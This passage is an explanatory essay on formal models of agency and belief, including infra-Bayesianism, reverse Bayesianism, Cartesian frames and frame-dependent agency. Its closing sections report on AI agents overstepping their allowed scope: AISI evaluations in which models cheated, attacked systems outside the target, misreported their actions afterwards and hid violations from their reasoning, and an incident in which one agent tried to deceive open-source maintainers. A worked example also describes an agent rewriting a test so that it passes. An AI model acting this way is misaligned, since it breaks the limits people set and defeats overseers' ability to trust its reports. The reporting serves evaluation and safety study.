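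*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this device to build a suitable class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper was the first to solve the problem but did not fully state or prove the version Kalai and Lehrer had posed. Their own class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. They prove that Bayesian players in a known, endlessly repeated game approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. They prove the same for unknown games when the players use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

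These strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, though no one can tell how close each guess is. That is better than anyone has shown for AIXI. The players still need unlimited computing time, and they must all consult the same oracle, which fixes in advance how their beliefs about each other fit together. A grain of truth doesn't protect against dogma either, since Leike and Hutter's construction works for Bayesian learners in general if the designer can reweight the prior. Thompson sampling offers some protection, because a player who is 95% sure of hell will still draw another hypothesis about one time in twenty, and may then try the forbidden action.

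Other researchers have made AIXI's own actions part of what it predicts, most simply by applying Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. They prove that even in a trivial environment where each percept copies the last action, there are sequences of actions for which the prior never becomes reliably certain that the next percept will match. After a standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the prior learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. The failure requires actions chosen to defeat the learner, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose them.

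*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving agents beliefs about universes that include the agents themselves. It uses reflective oracles to ensure a grain of truth. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs each gain by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent expects its twin to match its choice, so it cooperates. Defenders of causal decision theory would reply that the choice has no effect on the twin, so defecting is still better. The larger hypothesis space doesn't settle that dispute, because someone still has to decide how the agent should use its beliefs to evaluate an action.

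### Sets of distributions and the worst case

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) offers infra-Bayesianism as a solution to the failure of realizability. The approach gives up the aim of including the true world as an exact hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions within it. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by its expected value under the least favourable distribution and picks the policy with the highest such value.

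*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple problems. In one test, the first of two levers pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step, and an opponent may be controlling them. The agent always pulls the second lever because its worst-case probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It ignores any winning streak on the first lever, since an opponent could have arranged it.

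A Bayesian discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, but an infra-Bayesian needs a different update rule. It stores each distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and values a return f at λE(f) + b, where E is the expected value under μ. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to b the value it had expected from those histories. Without this step, an observation could change which distribution is least favourable and make the agent abandon a plan it had been right to adopt.

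A second test measures how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats "safe" and "risky" as a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, whereas each Bayesian agent starts with a definite estimate of how likely they are. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

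| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right estimate and far better than one with the wrong estimate. When nearly every world is safe, its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's, because it keeps avoiding a lever that is almost always harmless.

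The designer still chooses the set. If the second lever could yield as little as 0.1, the guarantee of 0.4 would be false. If the set had not included risky worlds, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the trap. Infra-Bayesianism requires only that the truth lie somewhere in a set, rather than that one hypothesis be exactly true. A wider set meets that requirement more easily but makes the agent more cautious. Aryal and colleagues' agent also handles only small problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing states.

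### Adding a possibility

People don't start with every possibility in mind. McCarthy's puzzle solver may think of a bridge only after hearing about one. Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when a person begins to consider a possibility that had no place in their earlier beliefs. Bayes' rule doesn't cover such cases.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, the new probabilities π₁ and the old ones π₀ must satisfy

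π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for all events E and F that the person could already describe. Suppose someone gives two explanations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then thinks of a third and gives it 0.1. The first two share the remaining 0.9 in the old ratio and become 0.54 and 0.36. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If the person later rules out the newcomer, ordinary updating restores 0.6 and 0.4.

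The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get, which can matter more than the ratio between the old ones. Suppose the cook has opened ten eggs, found eight of them bad, and only then thinks of a supplier with 80% bad eggs. If this supplier had been on the list from the start with a probability of 0.1, and the other two had shared the rest equally, it would now be about 184,000 times as likely as the 10% supplier. If the cook instead gives it a probability of 0.1 now, the eggs already opened don't raise its probability. Both methods keep the ratio between the two old suppliers, so reverse Bayesianism permits both.

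The original rule also applies only after the new possibility has come up, so it doesn't cover a person who suspects they have missed something but doesn't know what. Karni and Vierø later extended it to such cases. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same idea to someone who samples objects and may find a kind they haven't seen before. The relative probabilities of the kinds already seen stay the same when a new one appears.

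### When the old ratios should change

The philosopher Anna Mahtani objects that the rule can contradict itself. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has 0.5. Then you realize there may be a second tenant. If you give this person 0.2 and keep the ratio of Bob to the landlord, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each. But "a tenant is singing" now has 0.6, so its ratio to the landlord has changed from 1 to 1.5. You can keep both ratios only by giving the second tenant a probability of zero.

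A defender of the rule can answer that the old event was the set of situations you had in mind, which involved only Bob. The rule then preserves the ratio of Bob's probability to the landlord's, and the words "a tenant" now cover more situations. This answer works here, but it requires a way to tell which descriptions keep their meaning when the space grows.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give cases where the ratio should change even though the descriptions stay the same. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests the two may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to innocent friendship than it did before.

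It may help to keep the old ratio only among the possibilities you had already considered. Suppose that you gave an affair 0.8 and friendship 0.2, and that your new probabilities are these:

| Possibility | New probability |
|---|---|
| An affair | 0.4 |
| Friendship, without a party | 0.1 |
| Friendship, with a party | 0.5 |

If you set the party aside, an affair is still four times as likely as friendship. But the total probability of friendship has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, because the party is a new way for friendship to be true.

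This repair fails in another of Steele and Stefánsson's cases, where the person draws a new distinction among familiar possibilities. You wonder whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, then realize that its language may be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is unsophisticated and would probably choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. "Thriller" and "comedy" already covered every film you can now imagine, so there is nothing to set aside, and the repaired rule would forbid any change in their probabilities.

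One reply is that two things happened at once, which *Unforeseen Evidence* models as two steps. The person first extends the old probabilities to the larger space and then updates on evidence in the ordinary way. Suppose, to simplify, that thriller and comedy each start at 0.5, that four thrillers in five have easy language, and that four comedies in five have difficult language. Distinguishing easy from difficult language leaves both genres at 0.5. If you then rule out difficult language because of the owner, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the second step changes nothing.

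The reply saves the rule, but only by treating your existing knowledge of the owner as new evidence. You learned no new fact between the two judgements. What you already knew became relevant only when you thought about language. If a forgotten or unused belief can count as new evidence, almost any change of ratio fits the two-step account, and the rule gives little guidance about what to believe. The rule is most useful when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, as when a new kind of object turns up in a sample.

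### Discovering new actions

Reverse Bayesianism enlarges the hypothesis space but doesn't specify when an agent should look for something new. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study that question for actions. Their agent faces a Markov decision process but starts out aware of only some of its actions. It can always take a special "explore" action, which may reveal one it didn't know about. For example, a first-time player of a video game may press keys at random to find out what they do.

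D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt in a given state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone gets closer with each failure, so D rises. A mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof may lose hope, so D falls. If the agent tests potential actions at random, D stays constant.

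Whether the agent can learn to act almost optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + ⋯. If D is always below 1 and this sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play whenever an undiscovered action would improve on the known ones. This is so even if the agent knows how many actions there are and the highest reward available. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm exists that succeeds with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. (If the agent has only one state and knows how many actions are missing, the impossibility result uses that number in place of 1.)

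The theorem follows from the probability of never finding the last action, which is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t). If each D is below 1, the product stays above zero when the sum is finite and falls to zero when it is infinite. Halpern and colleagues' example has D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², for which the probability of failing t times is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)). The table compares this with two easier searches:

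| Chance of success on attempt t | All 10 attempts fail | All 100 fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Always 1/10 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |

In the first search, the agent has at least a 50% chance of never finding the action, however long it looks. This is true even if it knows that a better action exists and exactly how much reward it would bring. In the second, the chance of success also shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent eventually finds the action.

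If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn in polynomial time, meaning the time is at most some fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and the required accuracy. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning may take exponential time. Halpern and colleagues suggest that designers use this growth rate to decide whether a robot should look for new actions itself or engineers should program them. For a helicopter whose controls have a limited number of settings, random testing keeps D constant, so the robot can learn in polynomial time.

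Their algorithm, URMAX, adapts an earlier one that assumes any action it hasn't tried enough will earn the maximum reward, and therefore tries it. URMAX treats "explore" the same way, but only until the sum of D(1, t) for a state reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the agent's number of states and δ is the probability of failure it accepts. With 10 states, δ at 5% and D constant at 0.1, that means 67 attempts per state. URMAX doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions. It starts with low guesses and keeps raising them.

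It does need to know D, which measures how hard it is to find something the agent has never thought of. Halpern and colleagues treat D as the agent's own estimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops looking too soon and treats its list of actions as complete. They also assume that exploring leaves the world unchanged. That is reasonable for a chess player thinking about moves, but a robot trying unfamiliar movements may break something.

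## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

URMAX can add actions to its list, but its designer has already decided which events count as the agent's actions and which count as the world's response. Every action set depends on this boundary. In AIXI's formula, the boundary is at a fixed channel for actions. In other cases, nobody may have thought much about where it should be. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent.

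A designer can draw the line between a language-model agent and its environment in several places. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, treats a single completion by the model as an action. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and its tool calls, is then part of the environment. If the harness refuses a tool call, the model has still acted, but the action has no effect. A company that sells the model and harness as one product could instead count both as the agent. The refused call would then be a step inside the agent rather than an action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that each agent has its own way of dividing the world. For an agent in training, the environment includes other agents as well as wind and gravity.

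### Options, environments and worlds

Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames to study such divisions mathematically. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define one as a triple (A, E, ·):

- A is the set of options from which the agent can choose.
- E is the set of environments, meaning the ways everything outside the agent could be.
- The dot is a function that takes an option a and an environment e and gives a possible world, a · e.

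This is a decision table like Savage's, without the probabilities and utilities. The difference is that one set of worlds can have many Cartesian frames, each dividing it differently. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a talk with the same title, uses the example of a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella:

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
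| No umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

A property is a set of worlds. For example, "it rains" is the set of the two worlds in the rain column. The agent can ensure a property if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside it. If the agent can do both, it controls the property. This person controls whether they carry an umbrella but not whether it rains, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

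An agent can observe a property S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that gives the same result as a₀ in worlds with S and as a₁ in worlds without S. The person in the table can't observe rain, because there is no row where they have an umbrella in rain but not in sun.

Suppose we add that row, "umbrella if and only if it rains". The person still can't observe rain, because the definition covers the two options in either order. They also need the opposite plan:

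| Added option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella if and only if it rains | Umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella if and only if it is sunny | No umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |

With all four rows, the person can observe rain, meaning they have every option of the form "if it rains, do this, and otherwise do that". The table doesn't include eyes, windows or weather forecasts. A robot with a working camera can't observe rain in this sense if its controller ignores the picture.

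*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that one could just as well start with the two new options, "match the weather" and "do the opposite", and build the others from them, even though carrying and not carrying naturally seem simpler. "Umbrella" is then the complicated plan of matching the weather if it rains and doing the opposite if it is sunny.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

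Garrabrant proves that no property can be both observable and controllable, provided there is at least one environment. Suppose that, in some environment, option a₀ leads to a world with S and a₁ to a world without it. If the agent could observe S, it would also have the option "if S, do as a₁ does, and otherwise do as a₀ does". In that environment, this option can't lead to a world with S, because it would then have to copy a₁, which leads to a world without S. It can't lead to a world without S either, because it would then have to copy a₀, which leads to a world with S. The environment alone must therefore determine any observable property. It can't determine a controllable one, because the agent has one option that ensures the property and another that prevents it. In the umbrella example, observing whether one is carrying the umbrella would require a plan to carry it if and only if one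 is not carrying it.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result in which both abilities come in degrees. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what it observes, and plasticity measures how much its observations influence what it does. When both are measured over the same period, their sum has an upper limit, so an agent can't maximize both. The paper's example is a mouse in a row of rooms numbered 0 to n, each with a lever and a light. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss decides. The mouse gets new information from the light in room 0 but can't affect it, while in room n it controls the light completely but gets no new information from it.

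Agent and environment are interchangeable in both theories. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table produces an agent that chooses between rain and sun. Nothing in the mathematics explains why a person makes choices and the weather doesn't. The theory of Cartesian frames assumes that the agent can freely choose any row.

### Moving the line

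Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that turn one Cartesian frame into another. One of these, committing, removes options. If the person with four options commits to ignoring the weather, only the first two rows remain, and they can no longer observe rain, even though their eyesight has not changed.

Committing can also model options an agent hasn't discovered. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or a highway that is always worth 5. The driver then discovers a country road, always worth 6. Mathematically, the driver before the discovery is the same as a driver who knows all three roads and has committed not to take the country road. The formalism can therefore relate a table that omits the saucer to one that includes it, but only after somebody has thought of the saucer.

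Assuming removes environments, which are the table's columns. Suppose we add a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. All four rows then contain the meteor world, so no property can contain all of one row and none of another, and the person controls nothing. If we assume no meteor, the column disappears and control returns. The person has gained no power, because the only change is that whoever drew the table dropped a state, as Savage allowed for states that seem virtually impossible.

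Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. Suppose the person with four options lets a flatmate decide whether they carry the umbrella on rainy days. The operation works as follows:

1. Group the options by what they do in rain. "Umbrella" and "umbrella if and only if it rains" form one group, and the other two options form the second.
2. Let the environment choose the group as well as the weather, which makes four environments.
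3. Let the agent choose one option from each group in advance, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 new options.

The possible worlds are the same as before, but the person no longer controls whether they carry an umbrella, because when it rains, the flatmate decides. Internalizing does the reverse and treats part of the environment as the agent's choice. We can take both operations to extremes, starting from the person with two options. The table leaves out properties that are true in every world or in none.

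| Where the line is | Options | Environments | Agent controls | Agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person chooses the umbrella | 2 | 2 | Whether they carry it | Nothing |
| The umbrella choice is externalized | 1 | 4 | Nothing | Everything |
| The weather is internalized | 4 | 1 | Everything | Nothing |

The agent in the second row observes everything only in a trivial sense. It has a single option, so every plan of the form "if this, do that" reduces to taking that option.

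Changing the outcome categories can also change the set of options. Suppose the worlds differ only in whether the person gets wet, which happens only when it rains and they have no umbrella. "Umbrella" and "umbrella if and only if it rains" now have identical rows, and the other two options' rows match each other. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options with identical rows as the same option, so the person has two options instead of four.

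### Boundaries and frames

Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* distinguishes two ways to separate an agent from its environment. People usually picture a boundary, which is something like a skin, with some objects inside and the rest outside. A Cartesian frame instead treats each possible state of the whole world as a pair, made up of a state of the agent and a state of the environment.

Every boundary gives a Cartesian frame, but some Cartesian frames don't come from any boundary. A boundary around the person and the umbrella gives the first table. The same four worlds can also be divided by two questions, whether the umbrella matches the weather and whether it is raining. Each pair of answers picks out exactly one world, so an agent could choose the first answer and the environment the second. But the match is not an object in the scene, so no boundary could enclose it.

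Garrabrant prefers frames because genes, memes and algorithms don't have clear physical boundaries. This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If we draw a boundary around one of the two computers, the table has a column for each move the other twin could make, and defecting is better in both columns. If the agent is instead the program that both computers run, one choice determines both moves, so the table has two rows and one column, and cooperating is better. *Boundaries vs Frames* describes the main problem of decision theory as how to think of the world as a function of one's actions, which is what such a table specifies. The formalism can express both tables, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

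Garrabrant also allows thick boundaries, which belong to both sides. The inside and outside are then independent only once the state of the boundary is fixed. Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries prompted the post, objected to the terminology because social boundaries often don't follow the division of the world into physical objects. Critch suggested "partition" for dividing objects and "factorization" for dividing states, and Garrabrant agreed this was clearer.

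### Is agency relative to a reference frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on where we draw the boundary between it and its environment, and on three other choices. They start from a 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which a system has agency if it is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments about how to judge these four properties.

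Someone could accept this and still believe that whether a thermostat is an agent doesn't depend on the frame. The argument counts against that belief more for some properties than for others.

**Individuality.** In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, in a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent could include the whole network or only its last few layers. Some quantities, such as the optimal policy, depend on this choice. But a person and a person with a stick are different systems, so we would expect their properties to differ. Each has a definite weight, and there could also be a definite answer to whether each is an agent. Abel and colleagues accept that individuality may differ in kind from the other properties, so they don't rest their case on it alone.

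**Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't knock itself over. Researchers have developed tests for finding agents in causal models, and the results depend on which variables the model includes. If a model left out the wrecking ball, the wall might look like the source of its own fall. That would be a flaw in the model and a reason to add the ball.

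Two models of the same system can contain different agents and both be correct. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a learning system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward. The actor tries to get a high prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is maximizing the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler model, with one agent that maximizes the reward, is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that both give the same probabilities for outcomes under every intervention that the translation between them covers. Whether the abstraction is valid doesn't depend on which model people choose to use.

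**Goals.** We can describe any system as if it had a goal. We could say that a rock rolling downhill has the goal of reaching the bottom, or that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C has the goal of 20°C. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues rightly infer that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Jørgensen and colleagues give a reason to prefer one such principle. They point out that a constant reward yields no false predictions only because it yields no real ones, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when something else in the system changes. The broken thermostat fails this test because its output is the same whatever happens to the heater or the room.

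A fixed policy that assigns an action to every state is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. "Adaptive" is therefore ambiguous, and once we specify which change we mean, everyone should agree on whether the policy is adaptive.

*How Do Causes Depend on Us* distinguishes two kinds of claims. Some have a hidden parameter, and are true or false only once the context supplies its value. For example, "The train is moving at 100 km/h" leaves out "relative to the track". Others describe physical structures that don't depend on people, although facts about people explain why they care about those structures rather than others that are equally real. Claims about adaptivity seem to be of the first kind. A claim of either kind can be true for everybody if it spells out what it is relative to.

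Abel and colleagues therefore give good reasons to state a reference frame whenever we call something an agent. To show that there is no further fact about whether something is an agent, they would also need to show that no reference frame is better than another. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but leave open how people should choose one and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

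### Some divisions predict better than others

Jørgensen and colleagues adopt that criterion, treating a group as a single agent when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much their own country should pollute. Citizens benefit from their country's pollution up to a point but suffer from the world's total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then treated each country as one agent with preferences of its own and tried to predict how much it would pollute. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the result from before the change.

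| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The line runs around each country in all three cases, but it is useful in only the first two. Its usefulness depends on how the citizens' choices combine, which is a fact about the countries rather than the observer. The experiment is a deliberately simple proof of concept, and it assumes that a change in citizens' wishes affects only one part of a country's preferences. This is known to hold for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, so that test was favourable. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, the outcome depends partly on luck, and even the baseline had a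 large error.

Others think prediction is the wrong test. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a system can behave like an agent without having the internal processes that agency requires. Philip Ball's *DiFrisco and Gawne response* argues that agency is a real property of living organisms, arising from molecular and evolutionary mechanisms much as phase transitions arise from interactions between molecules. Both views are compatible with needing a reference frame to measure agency, but not with treating agency as merely a convenient description.

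A practical way for someone designing or checking an AI system to choose a line is to decide what they need to predict, then see which line gives the best predictions. Cartesian frames alone aren't enough for this comparison because they contain no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to future work. The best line may differ between tasks. An engineer training a language model can adjust only the model, so it makes sense to draw the line where the model generates text. A customer who wants to know which files the product might delete needs a line around both the model and its harness, because an update to the harness can change the answer even if the model doesn't change.

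## Language-model agents that act outside the stated scope

A customer who treats the model and its harness as one system still has to find out what the product can do. Even a very short tool list can allow a wide range of actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has long used hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string called a flag. In an early round, AISI (2024) gave the models a Python interpreter, a command line and file-editing tools, with some specialist software for the harder exercises. The interpreter and the command line can each run any program a model writes.

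The agent's reachable actions depend on several layers besides the account's permissions. The harness passes on only calls that fit a tool's definition. Passwords and access keys stored on the machine determine which services it can use, and the network settings determine which other machines it can contact. Some developers also add filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous activity.

A rule in a prompt, such as "Edit only the files in this folder", is text that can influence what the model does, but a command that changes another folder would still succeed. Training mostly affects which actions the model considers, because it shapes which steps the model proposes and which ones it rejects.

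### A file editor with a command line

Suppose a developer gives an agent tools to read files, write files and run commands. The prompt asks it to repair a program that fails a test. It tells the agent to stay inside the project's folder, install any library it needs and ask the user if anything is unclear. The three kinds of action might then come apart like this:

| Possible action | Declared? | Reachable? | Considered? |
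|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the faulty function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask the user what the function should do | Yes | Yes | No |
| Install a missing library | Yes | No, because the network blocks the download | Yes |
| Rewrite the test so that the program passes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Delete another project's folder | No | Yes | No |

The agent will not delete the other folder if it never considers doing so, but a different model might consider it, or the same model might after an hour of failed repairs. Rewriting the test is harder to classify. It breaks no written rule, because the test is inside the project's folder, but the developer would probably be annoyed.

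If the agent could only read and write files, the developer could list everything it could change. A command line makes this impossible. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible commands of 100 characters, but the number is not the main obstacle. The developer needs to know what the commands do, and no checker can work that out in every case. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete a certain file. Someone could take any calculation, add an instruction to delete the file at the end, and use the checker to learn whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every calculation. (The proof assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer the check is possible in principle but hopelessly slow.)

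A command's effects also depend on things outside its text, such as the behaviour of a distant server. Some commands add to the reachable actions, for example by downloading a new program. The developer can still limit the reachable actions without listing them. If the machine has no network connection, no command can contact another machine.

### Cheating in cyber evaluations

AISI's hacking exercises require a model to break into systems in a simulated environment, but each task has a scope and a set of rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, measured how often models went outside the scope or broke the rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it to reach its goal through "a shortcut, workaround, or unintended solution" that the task should not permit. The model doesn't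 have to know that it is breaking a rule or intend to deceive anyone.

To label the runs, AISI used another language model as a monitor. The monitor read each run's reasoning and actions, and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if few of the remaining flags are false alarms. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models:

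| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

None of the models were prompted to cheat, but some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems other than the target, and some probed the evaluation software for the answer.

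AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and infers that cheating depends on the details of training as well as on capability. Five models from two developers are too few to rule out a trend. Chance could also move GPT-5.4's rate by about three percentage points either way, so if the other models had similar numbers of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

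AISI also asked the models afterwards about their behaviour. They did not consistently admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said it was allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably show their violations either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides how much to write, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. From these records, a reader can't tell whether the model overlooked the rule or considered it without writing that down. Other records clearly show that the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

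### Nineteen actions on the real internet

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, identifies 19 actions in 10 of these runs that went beyond the exercise and onto the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of those 10 runs involved its model Mythos 5.

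| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one long line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to tamper with a real open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

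AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. The internet access was meant for downloading tools, but the agents could use it for any other purpose. AISI writes that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

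According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it did not specify which uses of the open internet were allowed. AISI also had not told the agents not to deceive people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In effect, AISI relied on training to keep such actions out of the options the agents considered. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, but AISI notes that other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

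The actions agents could take also changed between runs. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI could not have found these options in its own tool list, because they did not exist when the evaluation began.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a wider range of settings. It collects 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, scores each case for overreach and deception. METR (2026) defines overreach in a progress report as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

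The scores fall into four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, and a language model ranks the incidents within each tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

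The cases came from three sources:

- 18 came from METR's own evaluations. METR picked the most interesting after a quick review of a much larger number, including more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.
- 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened during real use. Anthropic had published 21 of them and OpenAI three.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

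METR's catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it shows that overreach happens outside them, but it can't be used to estimate how often. It also can't be used to compare developers, because a company that publishes more about its models' failures will have more entries. METR acknowledges that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not notice or report.

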